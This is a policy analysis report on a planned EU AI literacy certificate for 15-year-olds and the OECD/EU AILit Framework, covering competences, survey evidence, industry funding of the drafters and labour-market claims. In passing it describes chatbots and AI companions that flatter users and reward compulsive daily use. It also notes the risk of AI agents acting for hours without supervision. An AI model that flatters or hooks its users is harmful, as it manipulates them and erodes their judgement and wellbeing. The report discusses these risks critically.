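At the certificate's announcement, Commissioner Mînzatu said she wants it to teach pupils how AI works, how to verify its answers, how to recognise manipulation and when to "switch off", Naharnet reports. Her remark is the best clue to the certificate's content.

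The table matches these aims to the framework. The matching is the author's own, and the Commission may see the connections differently.

| Aim | Closest competences | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how AI works | Engage 1, Engage 2, Manage 2 | Well: pupils recognise AI, explain it and tell apart different kinds of system |
| Check what AI says | Engage 3, Manage 4 | Well: pupils judge outputs and monitor AI while they work |
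| Spot manipulation | Engage 1, Engage 4, Engage 6 | Partly: the most relevant content is at the advanced level |
| Know when to switch off | Manage 1, Manage 3 | Partly: they cover when a task needs AI, but not when to stop using a device |

Of the certificate's aims, the one on manipulation depends most on which level the Commission sets as the standard. The framework covers persuasive design (Engage 1) and deliberate bias (Engage 6) only at the advanced level. If the Commission chooses the intermediate level for 15-year-olds, the certificate would cover manipulation mainly through Engage 4, on feeds and recommendations. A pupil could then earn it without having considered why a chatbot flatters its users. The Commission could avoid this by requiring the advanced level for Engage 1 and Engage 6 and a lower level for the other competences.

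Engage 3 trains pupils to catch an AI system's mistakes, but manipulation by other people is a separate problem. Fact-checking will expose some deliberate falsehoods. Recognising that someone sent a fake video of a classmate in order to deceive also involves asking who made it and why. The framework mentions deepfakes mainly as something pupils should not make.

"Switch off" can mean choosing to write an essay without a chatbot, which Manage 1 and Manage 3 cover. It can also mean putting the phone away late at night after hours of talking to an AI companion. If Mînzatu meant both, the learner expectations will not be enough, and the Commission will have to draw on other parts of the framework or write something new.

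On this matching, the four aims cover nine of the 19 competences: five from Engage with AI and all four from Manage AI. They leave out Engage 5, on energy and natural resources, Engage 7, on ethical principles, and all of Create with AI and Shape AI. A more generous reading would include Shape 1, since a pupil who asks whom a system serves is better able to notice manipulation, and Shape 3, since the choice of data is part of how AI works. Create 4 could arguably be included too, because it deals with authenticity. Even then, the other three competences in Create and two of the four in Shape would be left out.

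The certificate's aims all focus on protecting pupils from being misled, whereas the framework also includes developing their own ideas with AI and helping to improve AI systems. Starting with protection has practical advantages. A pupil can check a text alone in half an hour, while the asthma-warning project in Shape 4 takes a team and several stages of work. Schools with few computer science teachers would also find a narrower certificate easier to offer.

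The drawback is that "AI literacy" would cover less on the certificate than it does in the framework, and employers or parents might not notice. The Commission could address this by listing the certified competences on the certificate. It may also choose a broader set of competences, since a remark at a press conference does not bind the people who write the learning outcomes.

### Other measures that bear on delivery

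Several parts of the package could help schools teach for the certificate, but none of the published descriptions gives them a formal role in it.

The European Digital Infrastructure Consortium on Education (EDU-EDIC) lets governments build digital services for schools together. The European Commission's *Member States join forces to develop sovereign digital infrastructure on education* lists its members as Belgium, Croatia, Finland, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain, and gives its seat as The Hague. These eight countries joined the consortium, not the certificate pilot. That article dates the founding decision to 4 November, but InfoEUROPA's *Decisión Consorcio de Infraestructuras Digitales Europeas para la Educación* (2026) shows that the decision is from 3 November and appeared in the EU's Official Journal a day later.

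The consortium will work on common technical standards, secure exchange of educational data, European AI tools for teaching, and support for the companies that make them. Secure data exchange could matter for a certificate that pupils take from one country to another, and a shared platform could deliver the same tasks to schools in several countries. Judith Tielen, the Dutch minister for primary and secondary education, mentioned "AI-supported reviewing of schoolwork" among the new kinds of classroom software that schools should be able to trust to be safe.

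These are possibilities, and the consortium is new. It officially launched on 20 November, the day the Commission had also scheduled a summit to begin carrying out the package. The European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education* quotes a launch statement in which Mînzatu listed cloud infrastructure, AI for education, data exchange and the education technology industry as areas for joint work. The statement does not mention assessment or the certificate. Planning a pilot for the following autumn around services that do not exist yet would be risky.

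A new EU Network of Advisory and Support Services is supposed to help schools. From 2027 it will connect national and regional services that advise schools on leadership, well-being, cooperation with parents, and readiness for digital tools and AI. Erasmus+ will help fund 30 new regional services, roughly one for each member state, so most schools in a large country would still depend on whatever advice their own authorities provide.

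Teachers may get some training through the Teacher Academies 2.0, a revised EU scheme that will focus on new teachers and school leaders from 2027, but most of the people who would prepare 15-year-olds for the certificate are in neither group. The proposed recommendation on the teaching profession asks member states to give teachers a say in how they use AI. The European School Alliances, which will link schools in different countries, have a different purpose, since each must improve pupils' results in at least one basic skill.

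The European Healthy Screens Pledge comes closest to the second meaning of "switch off". The Commission intends to propose shared tools and advice that would help schools, parents and pupils to stay safe on the internet, manage the hours spent on screens and keep enough time for life away from them. The pledge will build on a 2026 Commission policy paper about children's online safety. The competences don't cover limiting one's own use. The pledge could supply material on this if the people drafting it work with those writing the learning outcomes.

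The pledge also comes alongside a separate effort to restrict young teenagers' access to social media by law. Mînzatu told reporters that teaching AI did not conflict with restricting social media, because tutoring and personalised learning have nothing to do with the "addictive algorithms" of platforms. The distinction is less clear in the framework, where pupils learn to look for the same habit-forming features in chatbots as in other apps.

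## What supporters and critics say

None of the main organisations in this debate opposes teaching pupils about AI, but they disagree about how urgent it is, what schools should do first, who should write the guidance and how far it should go. Most of the critical statements are about EU education policy more broadly, so how they apply to the certificate is partly inferred.

### The case for acting now

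The Commission and the OECD argue that teenagers already use AI and get too little help with it from schools. Before the draft came out, Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, wrote in *New AI Literacy Framework to Equip Youth in an Age of AI* that "few education systems prepare students to engage deeply with AI". He warned that this could leave future generations unprepared for a fast-changing digital economy.

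Some evidence suggests that guidance lags behind the use of AI in schools. The European Commission's *Early adopters show how GenAI is reshaping secondary education* (2025) summarises interviews and focus groups in Finland, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg and Spain, where generative AI reached classrooms long before policies and training were ready. In the Vodafone Foundation's *AI in European schools* (2025), fewer than half of pupils feel that their school prepares them adequately for AI. The interviews cover early adopters, so they can't show what happens in an average school. The Vodafone figure measures how prepared pupils feel, which may differ from what they know.

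The Commission says that schools lack a shared definition of AI literacy, though many definitions exist. The OECD and European Union drew on earlier work by UNESCO, Digital Promise, AI4K12, ETS and aiEDU, as well as the Commission's own DigComp. When the draft appeared, Downes, a Canadian writer on education, introduced it with the words "Yes, it's another AI literacy framework". Unlike most of the others, the AILit Framework has EU backing and a place in PISA, which give it a better chance of becoming the common reference, provided ministries use it.

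The third argument is political. Mînzatu argued at the launch that Europe needs people who understand AI and use it responsibly to stay competitive and hold its democracy and society together, according to The Brussels Times' *EU, OECD unveil AI literacy plan to redefine classrooms* (2026). The point about competitiveness depends largely on how many jobs will require AI skills. AI literacy could plausibly help democracy, since pupils who have studied recommendation systems may be harder to mislead at election time. But this assumes that they will still apply at 18 what they learned at 15, and that the lessons change how they behave as well as what they can explain.

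### How reliable the usage figures are

The Commission's launch page cites no source for its claim that 68% of teenagers use AI, so readers can't tell which teenagers the figure covers or what counts as use.

The framework's figures of 88% and 96% have a clearer origin, but they come from a survey sponsored by Google. Google's *What 7,000 teens in Europe told us about the future of technology* lists the seven countries surveyed: Ireland, Poland, Greece, Spain, Italy, France and Sweden. Livity's *The Future Report* (2025) describes Livity as an independent youth agency that led the research with Google's support. Google also has an interest in the policy debate. The page for Google's *The Future Report* (2025) invites outside experts to discuss what the results mean for digital policy, including restrictions on young people's access. Google's summary doesn't explain how Livity recruited the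 teenagers, and a sample of keen internet users would overstate AI use.

Three other surveys can serve as a check. Google and Livity also questioned British teenagers, and Google published the results in *Read The Future Report, our research elevating teen voices across the UK*. EU Kids Online, an academic research network, surveyed children across Europe in 2025, and the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports the survey's average. Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026) covers Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. The Lisbon Council's *Teenagers' attitudes toward AI* (2026) gives the number of teenagers in that survey.

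| Survey | Young people | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Livity, seven EU countries | More than 7,000, aged 13 to 18 | At least a few times a week: 88% of those aged 13 to 15, 96% of those aged 16 to 18. Daily or almost daily: 40% overall |
| Google and Livity, UK | More than 6,000 teenagers | Several times a week: 74% |
| EU Kids Online | Aged 9 to 16 | Any use of generative AI: 72% on average |
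| Common Sense Media | 557, aged 12 to 17 | Daily: more than a third |

The British result is the most useful comparison, because the same agency asked about similar uses and got a much lower figure. The gap may reflect real differences between countries or small differences in how the questions were worded. EU Kids Online includes younger children, which probably lowers its average. The two figures for daily use are close.

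Research not funded by Google therefore also supports the claim that most teenagers use AI, but it is less certain that nearly all of them use it every week. Only 46% of teenagers in the Google survey check information against other sources, and 28% say their school has approved no AI tools.

### Teachers and basic skills first

Education unions accept the goal but worry about how schools will reach it. The framework contributes to the Union of Skills, the Commission's wider education and training strategy. The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE), a federation of 123 unions, welcomed that strategy. But ETUCE's paper *Union of Skills* (2025) says that the Commission and governments "must work closely with the teaching profession to ensure meaningful and lasting change", and that spending on security must not come at the expense of public investment in education.

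CESI, a European confederation of independent unions, is more concerned about space in the school timetable. During an earlier EU consultation on digital skills, it supported more teaching about digital technology. But CESI's *Digital education and skills* warns that curricula "must not be emptied of subjects" that help students "become responsible citizens", naming history, politics and ethics.

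A stricter version of this argument, which is the author's own, is that schools should put basic skills before AI literacy. Many 15-year-olds in the EU read poorly, and a pupil who can't follow a historical source can't use it to check an AI-generated account of the same event. An hour of reading practice might do more for that pupil's AI literacy than an hour on chatbots.

Supporters reply that schools don't have to choose between AI literacy and existing subjects. Schleicher wants pupils to learn about AI within those subjects, because statistics and probability help to explain how AI models work and history lessons already deal with the validity of sources. Rowe says that people in the consultation asked for a flexible classroom resource "rather than introducing an additional subject area". This only partly answers CESI's fear that history would lose its place, because a history lesson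 spent on AI-generated interpretations still takes time from something else in the history course.

Mînzatu has also defended digital skills as basic in their own right, calling them "essential for everyday life and future-proof jobs". Her comment accompanied a survey, reported in Creatives Unite's *Eurobarometer*, in which Europeans ranked digital skills at school alongside reading, mathematics and science. The survey shows public support for the policy, but it does not show whether a weak reader should spend the next hour on AI.

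Supporters and critics disagree less about teachers. Citing the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, the OECD and European Union report that one teacher in three uses AI and that three in four say they lack the knowledge and skills to teach with it. They warn that expecting schools to teach AI literacy without investing time and money in training could add to the pressure teachers already face. Ministers took a similar view in their May conclusions. According to EPR's *Council of the EU Calls for Increased AI literacy of Teachers* (2026), the conclusions also say that AI should support teachers' autonomy and human contact in education, not replace them.

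The remaining dispute is about timing. The reported plan does not make the certificate pilot depend on how many teachers have been trained, so a union that wants training first has good reason to object to a 2027/28 start.

ETUCE has also drawn attention to the risks of AI tools in schools. Its list of articles, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes one from January 2026 about a report by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The risks of AI in education "currently outweigh the benefits", according to the article's headline. A school could accept that warning and still teach pupils about AI, since many of the framework's tasks need no AI tools.

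### Industry influence

Unions also object to commercial interests in education more generally. ETUCE's director, Jelmer Evers, wrote an opinion piece in November 2025 called "Education Is Not for Sale: Putting Public Good Before Profit", which ETUCE lists on its website. This report's own inference is that the concern applies to the AILit Framework, because an organisation that depends on technology companies for much of its money managed the drafting of a text on what pupils should learn about those companies' products.

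The organisation is CodeAI, which twin brothers Hadi and Ali Partovi founded in 2013 as Code.org to expand computer science in American schools. GeekWire's *Solidifying its shift to AI education, Code.org rebrands as CodeAI* puts its funding from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the Ballmer Group at nearly $60 million. Code.org's own donor list, *Supporters*, implies at least $80 million from the same four over the organisation's lifetime, with more than $30 million each from Amazon and Microsoft and more than $10 million each from Google and the Ballmer Group. The two sources may count different periods or kinds of gift. The list also shows more than $10 million from Facebook and names OpenAI among those that gave support in kind for the 2022 or 2023 financial year.

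Yongpradit, Weissman and Ellis (2026) write that CodeAI works with policymakers to make sure education in AI and computer science "is not optional". Pat Yongpradit and Veronica Ellis were also on the team that drafted the AILit Framework. Microsoft already offers training based on the framework, in *Use the AI Literacy Framework to clarify decisions*.

None of this proves that a donor influenced the text, but a donor can have an effect without asking for changes. People who work for an organisation with this mission are likely to assume that AI belongs in every pupil's education, and may not notice the assumption when they write.

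CodeAI's chief executive, Karim Meghji, describes its purpose differently, saying that the work of education now is to protect critical thinking and give children "the knowledge to question this technology". The European Commission and the OECD describe several safeguards. Their paper *A Common Effort to Advance AI Literacy* describes CodeAI as having a supporting role, alongside EU funding and an international expert group. One member of that group, Joseph South of the American education association ISTE+ASCD, says that new literacies such as this "cannot be defined by ten people in a conference room". The public consultation, held for that reason, drew over 2,000 people. Government representatives then approved the text for the OECD, and its open licence allows any ministry to adapt it.

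The safeguards are real but incomplete. Tara Nattrass of Lenovo, one of the 12 listed experts, left two months before the draft came out, so she could have influenced the draft but had no part in the group's revision of it. Five of the 12 were based in EU countries and four in the United States. None of the 12 is listed as a schoolteacher or union representative, and unions and professional associations sent only 2% of the survey replies. Including a union would have been feasible, since ETUCE sat on the expert group for the Commission's digital education guidelines of March 2026. The acknowledgements mention CodeAI and Lenovo but omit CodeAI's funders.

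The framework's content gives mixed evidence on whether it favours technology companies. It has pupils look for manipulative features in chatbots, compare AI systems' energy use and work out whose interests a system serves, which a text written to please those companies would be unlikely to do. But the final version still presents AI as a "creative partner", even though people in the consultation had complained that the picture of AI was too positive. It also relies on a Google-sponsored survey to show why schools should act, and cites Microsoft when it explains predictive and generative AI.

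All this justifies concern about independence but does not show bias. The Commission could reduce that concern by publishing who drafts the certificate's learning outcomes and tasks, and who funds them.

### Calls to go further

Other critics think schools are moving too slowly. The European Youth Forum, which represents youth organisations, says education systems "have largely failed to respond" to AI. It wants young people to debate AI's effects on the environment, mental health, social bonds and creativity, and to form their own positions. A teachers' union leader outside the EU also wants faster action. Daniel Kebede, general secretary of the UK's National Education Union, complains that the national curriculum barely mentions AI tools. He told the government that families "cannot wait 18 months" for action, the Morning Star (2026) reports.

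The framework partly meets the Youth Forum's request, though its competences barely cover well-being. Teenagers seem to want both practical help with AI and room to question it. In the Common Sense Media survey, 73% said they should prepare for the future by learning how best to use AI tools, and 62% agreed that using them would make children and teenagers less creative.

CodeAI's phrase "not optional" suggests that teaching should be compulsory. As this report's author sees it, the case for a separate compulsory subject is mainly about responsibility. If AI literacy is part of every subject, each teacher can assume that a colleague has covered it, whereas a separate subject has its own hours, a trained teacher and a place in school inspections. Rowe's reply about avoiding an additional subject applies here too, and the EU could not impose one. The certificate might go some way towards making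 someone responsible, since a school that enters pupils will have to decide who prepares them.

More computer science would help most with Shape AI, where pupils consider how people build and improve AI systems. The OECD and European Union treat computer science as one source among several, along with ethics, media literacy, data science and the social sciences. This broader base lets a school start with the teachers it has, but pupils may learn to discuss AI systems fluently with only a vague idea of how training works.

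Another objection, also the author's own, is that the framework gives little space to the risks of more advanced AI. Its introduction deals with disinformation, unsuitable content, stereotypes, privacy and emotional dependence, all risks that teenagers already face. The glossary defines AI agents as advanced systems that plan and carry out complex tasks autonomously in pursuit of general goals, but none of the 19 competences is about them. Manage 4, on monitoring AI during a task, comes closest. Pupils who will be adults by 2031 have reason to learn what can go wrong when a system acts for hours without supervision, and why people disagree about whether developers can keep much more capable systems under control.

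There is a fair case for leaving this out of primary school, where it could frighten children without giving them anything to do about it. The case is weaker for 15-year-olds, who already discuss war and climate change in class. A teacher could add AI agents to the lessons on monitoring and regulation without writing a new competence.

### Whether the content will date

The AILit Framework took more than a year to go from draft to final text, and the first certificates will come at least a year later. Some of what pupils learn for them may be out of date by then.

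One of the OECD and European Union's design principles is that the framework's knowledge and competences should stay relevant as AI develops, and they say they concentrated on competences that reach beyond particular tools or trends. People in the consultation agreed that the competences would remain valid as the technology changes, but this was a prediction, and they mostly liked the draft.

The reply is convincing for much of the text. Asking who benefits from a system, or whether a task needs AI at all, will still make sense with tools that nobody has built yet. The classroom tasks are more likely to become outdated. For example, the Create 3 exercise on comparing two prompts matters less as systems get better at handling vague requests. The glossary entry on artificial general intelligence may date even faster. It defines the term as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility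 and competence of a well-educated adult, and states that no such system currently exists.

A competence can stay relevant while the exercises used to teach it need to change. The maths comparison in Engage 3 works best if the AI tool makes mistakes often enough to show pupils why checking matters. If the tool is always right, they may conclude that checking is a waste of effort. Teachers would then need harder cases, such as a correct answer to the wrong question or a confident claim about a local event.

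The competences can therefore last longer than the examples. That suits a framework, which teachers can adapt, better than a certificate, whose tasks must be the same for many pupils. The Commission would have to review the tasks every year or so.

### The framework's description of AI

The framework's account of what AI lacks is the part most likely to become outdated, and some of it already is. In one knowledge statement, the OECD and European Union write that AI has no emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context or originality, although it simulates these in its outputs. Elsewhere they describe ethical judgement, creativity and awareness of context as abilities that AI can't offer, and they want pupils to keep qualities the technology can't imitate.

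Such statements mix what AI systems can do, which tests can settle, with what, if anything, they understand. If "originality" means producing a correct idea that people had not found, the claim was out of date when the framework appeared. In May 2026, a month earlier, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

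"Critical thinking" has a similar problem. If it means testing a claim and finding it false, the model did that too when it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture. The OECD and European Union also want critical thinkers to reflect on their own intentions, and a proof can't show whether an AI system does that.

Pupils still need to check AI outputs. The better reason to give them is that AI can be reliable at one task and unreliable at another, and can present a brilliant proof and an outdated restaurant tip in the same confident tone.

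No exam result, however, can decide whether AI systems understand anything. The framework states flatly that they work without consciousness, understanding or intention. An AI system's correct proof is compatible with that view, but also with the view that the system understands some mathematics. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what understanding requires. In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay et al. (2026) compare human and machine cognition function by function and argue that people hold persistent misconceptions about human exceptionalism as well as about AI's limits, and that both kinds affect how well people and AI work together.

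The OECD and European Union chose their wording to protect children who treat a chatbot as a friend. For a seven-year-old, "AI is not a person" is a useful rule, and a lesson on theories of mind would only make it less clear.

A 15-year-old who is taught the simplified claim that AI can't be original, and then sees it produce original work, may stop believing the rest of the lesson, including the warnings about manipulation. Pupils who underestimate AI are also poorly prepared for convincing fakes and for systems that carry out long plans. It would be more durable to teach that AI can produce new and correct work, that experts disagree about whether it understands what it produces, and that a friendly tone is no evidence that it cares. This would still protect pupils without making claims they could disprove at home.

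### AI lessons and social media limits

The Commission wants to certify 15-year-olds in AI while it pushes for laws restricting young teenagers' access to social media. A parent could reasonably find this inconsistent, because social media platforms use AI to choose what people see and chatbots can be just as hard to stop using.

Mînzatu's answer, as Naharnet reported it, is that AI tutoring is different from platforms' addictive algorithms. That distinction works well for a maths tutor that a school has chosen, but less well for the general chatbots and AI companions that teenagers choose themselves, some of which reward daily use and flatter the user. A rule aimed at such features in any product would be easier to defend than one that treats social media as harmful and AI as educational.

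A stronger defence of the two policies is that pupils can study a product without using it, just as schools teach about gambling without having pupils gamble. In Engage 1, pupils examine screenshots of persuasive features, and in Engage 4 they read case studies of recommendation systems, so a 13-year-old with no social media account could do both. Restrictions also end at a certain age, and pupils will need some judgement by then.

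The conflict is sharper in Create with AI, where pupils operate the tools themselves. Better Internet for Kids' *Almost all teenagers in Slovenia already use AI* reports that children under 13 may not use generative AI tools and that those under 18 need their parents' permission. Only a fifth of the Slovenian teenagers surveyed knew this. If those limits apply to the tools used in the certificate pilot, schools will need consent from the parents of every 15-year-old who takes part, or an assessment that pupils can complete without generative AI.

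## Will most jobs require safe AI use?

One argument for certifying 15-year-olds is that employers may come to require safe AI use for most jobs, which would leave pupils who never learn it with few jobs to choose from. This makes the certificate seem more urgent than the civic and safety arguments for AI literacy do, so it matters where the claim comes from and how well supported it is.

### Where the claim comes from

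The clearest statement of this claim is in News.at's *EU-Kommission plant freiwilligen KI-Führerschein für Schüler* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA from the day of the Commission's announcement. It says the EU and the OECD expect that most occupations will require safe handling of AI. This is APA's paraphrase, and it gives no quotation, figure or date and names no document. The sentence directly follows a mention of the AILit Framework, so readers will probably assume the claim comes from there.

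The framework and the reports on the package make weaker claims about work:

| Text | What it contains about work |
|---|---|
| Draft framework, May 2025 | AI literacy is essential for "preparing for the future of learning and work" |
| Abstract of the final framework, June 2026 | AI is growing across "civic, professional, and social domains" |
| EUbusiness on the package, November 2026 | The package reflects "changing labour market needs" |
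| Naharnet on the certificate, November 2026 | Mînzatu's reasons for the certificate, none of which concerns jobs |
| News.at on the certificate, November 2026 | Safe AI use will be a prerequisite for most occupations |

The draft came closest to the agency's version. One of its five categories of knowledge, "AI Reshapes Work and Human Roles", taught that AI automates structured tasks and transforms industries, so people have to adapt and retrain. The drafting team added that workers would need fluency in a range of technologies to succeed, but did not estimate how many jobs this would affect. The final framework has four categories, none of them about work, although its Manage AI competences still cover how to divide tasks between people and machines.

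The OECD and European Union write in the opening pages of the final version that schools should prepare young people for social, professional and private life, and that AI is spreading in all three. A journalist could fairly conclude that AI skills will matter at work, but "a prerequisite for most occupations" is a much stronger claim.

The claim also resembles an older one about digital skills. EU policy documents often state that 90% of jobs require at least basic digital skills, although only 56% of adults have them. A gap this large suggests that some people hold such jobs without the skills. "Require" can therefore mean only that a skill is useful in a job, not that employers reject everyone who lacks it.

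The headline's word for the certificate, "KI-Führerschein", means "AI driving licence". The comparison is misleading because drivers must have a licence, whereas News.at itself describes the certificate as voluntary.

### What the 2025 Eurobarometer can show

The final framework cites a 2025 Flash Eurobarometer, one of the Commission's short opinion polls, as evidence that AI literacy is urgent. In the poll, 63% of respondents agreed that everyone must be AI literate by 2030, and 81% thought all teachers should have the skills to use and understand AI.

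The 63% is the share of people who agree with a statement, not an estimate of the share of jobs that will need AI literacy, and respondents did not have to know anything about hiring to answer. The word "must" also makes the answer harder to interpret, because some people may have meant that employers will insist on AI literacy, and others that society ought to provide it. "Everyone" includes pensioners and others who don't work, so a respondent could have agreed while thinking about online fraud rather than jobs.

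The draft also cites the Vodafone Foundation's 2024 survey of 7,000 pupils aged 12 to 17, in which 74% believed that AI would play a significant role in their professional lives. This figure has the same weakness, because it measures only what teenagers expect. They may be right, but most of them had presumably never had a full-time job, and their expectations probably come from the same news reports and advertisements that adults see.

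A government can learn from polls like these that a policy would be popular, but forecasting what jobs will require takes data on what firms and workers do, preferably over several years to show the trend.

### Three claims in one

The statement that most jobs will require safe AI use can mean at least three things: that AI will affect some part of most jobs, that most workers will use it themselves, or that employers won't hire people who can't use it safely. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and only the last would make AI literacy a prerequisite.

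#### Is AI present in most jobs?

AI is already present in most office jobs under the AI Act's broad definition, which includes spam filters. That gives schools little reason to change anything, so it is more useful to ask how many firms have deliberately adopted AI.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks enterprises with at least ten employees every year whether they use AI. In 2025, 20% used at least one AI technology, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8% in 2023. The 2025 share was 55% among large enterprises but only 17% among small ones. It also varied by country, with 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania.

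These are percentages of firms, which are hard to convert into a percentage of jobs. Large firms employ many people each, so the share of employees whose firm uses AI is higher than 20%. But a firm counts as a user even if only its marketing department has the software. The survey also leaves out the very small businesses where many school-leavers start, such as hairdressers and garages.

If adoption kept rising by 6.5 percentage points a year, as it did between 2024 and 2025, about half of these enterprises would use AI by 2030. The yearly increase has been growing, so this could happen sooner. AI will therefore likely be present in most jobs by the time today's 15-year-olds are established at work, though probably later in Romania than in Denmark.

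#### Do most workers use it?

Most jobs did not require AI use in 2025. The Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed about 70,000 workers across all 27 EU member states in 2024 and 2025, and 30% of them used AI tools at work, mostly chatbots. In Eurostat's 2025 household survey, about 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI, but only 15% had used it for work. This 15% is lower than the Joint Research Centre's 30% partly because Eurostat's survey includes people without a job and covers only generative AI.

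The OECD and European Union cite Eurostat data in which people aged 16 to 24 use generative AI almost twice as often as the population as a whole. As they replace older workers, generative AI use at work should rise even if nobody changes their habits. But much of young people's use is for school or leisure, and a trainee electrician who used a chatbot for homework may have little use for one on a building site.

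Employers also influence how many people use AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) draws on surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are particularly useful, such as teaching, journalism and software development. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% where employers did not. Even in these occupations, just over half of the workers who got no encouragement had not tried chatbots.

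Most European workers will plausibly use AI within several years, given how fast use has grown. The evidence is weaker for care, cleaning, transport and construction, which employ many people. In those jobs, AI is more likely to plan workers' shifts or routes than to be a tool they operate.

#### Do employers insist on it?

Job advertisements are the most direct record of what employers ask for, and few ask for AI skills. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 1.8% of American job advertisements in 2024 asked for at least one AI skill, up from 1.4% the year before. Many of these were for specialists, such as people who build machine-learning systems. The figures are also two years old and American, so they are a poor guide to what European employers will want in 2031.

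Job advertisements can also understate demand. Few employers ask for email skills, because they take them for granted. If safe AI use becomes as ordinary, it could be essential and still never appear in an advertisement. The low share is therefore evidence against the claim that employers already insist on AI skills, but weaker evidence about future demand.

In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed 1,700 recruiters in the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of invented CVs for graphic designers, office assistants and software engineers, and asked whom they would invite to an interview. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. The skills also made up for some or all of the disadvantage of being older or having less formal education. For office assistants, a formal AI certificate reduced that disadvantage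 further.

This is the strongest hiring evidence for the certificate, because a school-leaver might apply for a job as an office assistant. But it shows that AI skills are an advantage rather than a requirement. If recruiters required them, they would have rejected nearly everyone without them, and the difference would have been far larger. Recruiters may also choose differently when filling a real vacancy. And the experiment tested AI skills as adults list them on a CV, which differ from a school certificate earned at 15. A recruiter who values a recent professional course may ignore a test that the applicant took years earlier.

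None of this evidence separates safe AI use from AI skill in general. An employer who wants someone "good with AI" may mainly want faster work. The CVs could not show whether the same employer would reject a fast worker who pastes customers' details into a public chatbot.

### Train staff or select them

An employer who needs staff to use AI safely can train them instead of hiring people who already know how, and EU law favours training.

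An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the duty on staff AI literacy in Article 4 of the AI Act. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to a policy brief by interface, a European think tank. Organisations that provide or deploy AI systems must now take "measures to support the development of AI literacy". These measures must still suit what staff already know, how they use the systems and whom the systems affect.

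The new wording calls for employers to help people learn, so a firm can comply by hiring a complete beginner and training that person properly. Some firms may still prefer applicants who need less training, because training costs money. The amendment weakens that incentive a little, since supporting staff takes less effort than ensuring that they reach a sufficient level.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, for example to sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Safe AI use is a condition of these people's jobs, but they are a small part of the workforce, and a general school certificate would not qualify anyone for the role.

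Employers have been slow to train workers in AI. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, surveyed workers in 11 member states in 2024. About four in ten saw a need to develop their AI skills, but only 15% had received any AI training. In *AI literacy at work*, Milikic reports on an early 2026 discussion between Konstantinos Pouliakas of Cedefop and Giulia Carsaniga of the EU AI Office, and calls aligning policy and practice "a strategic imperative".

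If firms will not train people in these skills, schools have more reason to do it. But the training gap may also mean that firms do not need the skills badly, since one would expect them to pay for more training if they did.

### Reasons to expect less demand

Present data can mislead about the 2030s, and several developments could make AI skills less important for getting a job than they look now.

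AI tools are becoming easier to use, and careful prompting matters less than it did. If this continues, nobody will need a course to get a useful answer, just as nobody needs one to use a search engine. This is a good argument against teaching people to operate AI but a weaker one against teaching them to use it safely, because an easy tool also makes it easy to share a confidential file or accept a wrong answer without reading it.

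AI agents could do much of the work that people now do with chatbots. A clerk might use a chatbot to write reminders for unpaid invoices, for example, but an agent could match payments to invoices, write the reminders and send them. The firm would then need someone to handle disputes and notice when the agent sends a reminder to a customer who has already paid. That job requires more judgement than the clerk's, but the firm may need only one person to do it in place of five clerks. A larger share of the remaining jobs would involve supervising AI, though fewer people would be employed in them.

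This could affect young people first, since beginners often get routine tasks. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After generative AI became widespread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark up to 2024.

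The two results are compatible, because the countries, periods and methods differ, and hiring may react before pay does. The American pattern could have other causes, such as higher interest rates or technology firms correcting for too much hiring during the pandemic, although the decline remained in comparisons of workers within the same firm. If AI is the cause, a certificate would not restore the lost vacancies, but it might help one applicant get ahead of another for those that remain.

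The certificate may also be out of date by the time a pupil looks for work. A pupil assessed in spring 2028 might start an apprenticeship in 2029, leave upper secondary school in 2031, or finish a three-year degree in 2034. The graduate would finish six years after the assessment, which is longer than the time between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the assessment itself. An employer in 2034 will have little reason to care which AI systems a pupil could handle in 2028. The apprentice's certificate would still be recent, so vocational pupils have the most to gain from it if employers take any notice.

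### Does judgement keep its value?

Supporters can accept nearly all of this and reply that AI literacy was never mainly about operating tools. The drafting team wrote in 2025 that people would have to decide which tasks suit machines and must remain responsible for decisions involving human judgement and ethics. On this view, easier tools and more capable agents make it more important to know when to trust their results.

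An experiment with management consultants supports the reply. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group realistic tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced clearly better results. The researchers also designed a business problem that the model tended to get wrong, because solving it required combining figures with details from interviews. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those without.

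The consultants were well educated and used to checking evidence, yet many accepted a plausible wrong answer. Someone who could tell the two kinds of task apart would have been more useful to the firm than someone who used AI for everything or for nothing.

The experiment is old for this field, and current models would probably solve the problem that GPT-4 could not. Where AI makes very few mistakes, a person who overrules it may do more harm than good. Checking AI's work is useful only where people can still find errors that it misses, or where somebody has to answer for the decision. The need for accountability should last longer, because a customer who loses money will want to hold a person or firm responsible, however accurate the system usually is.

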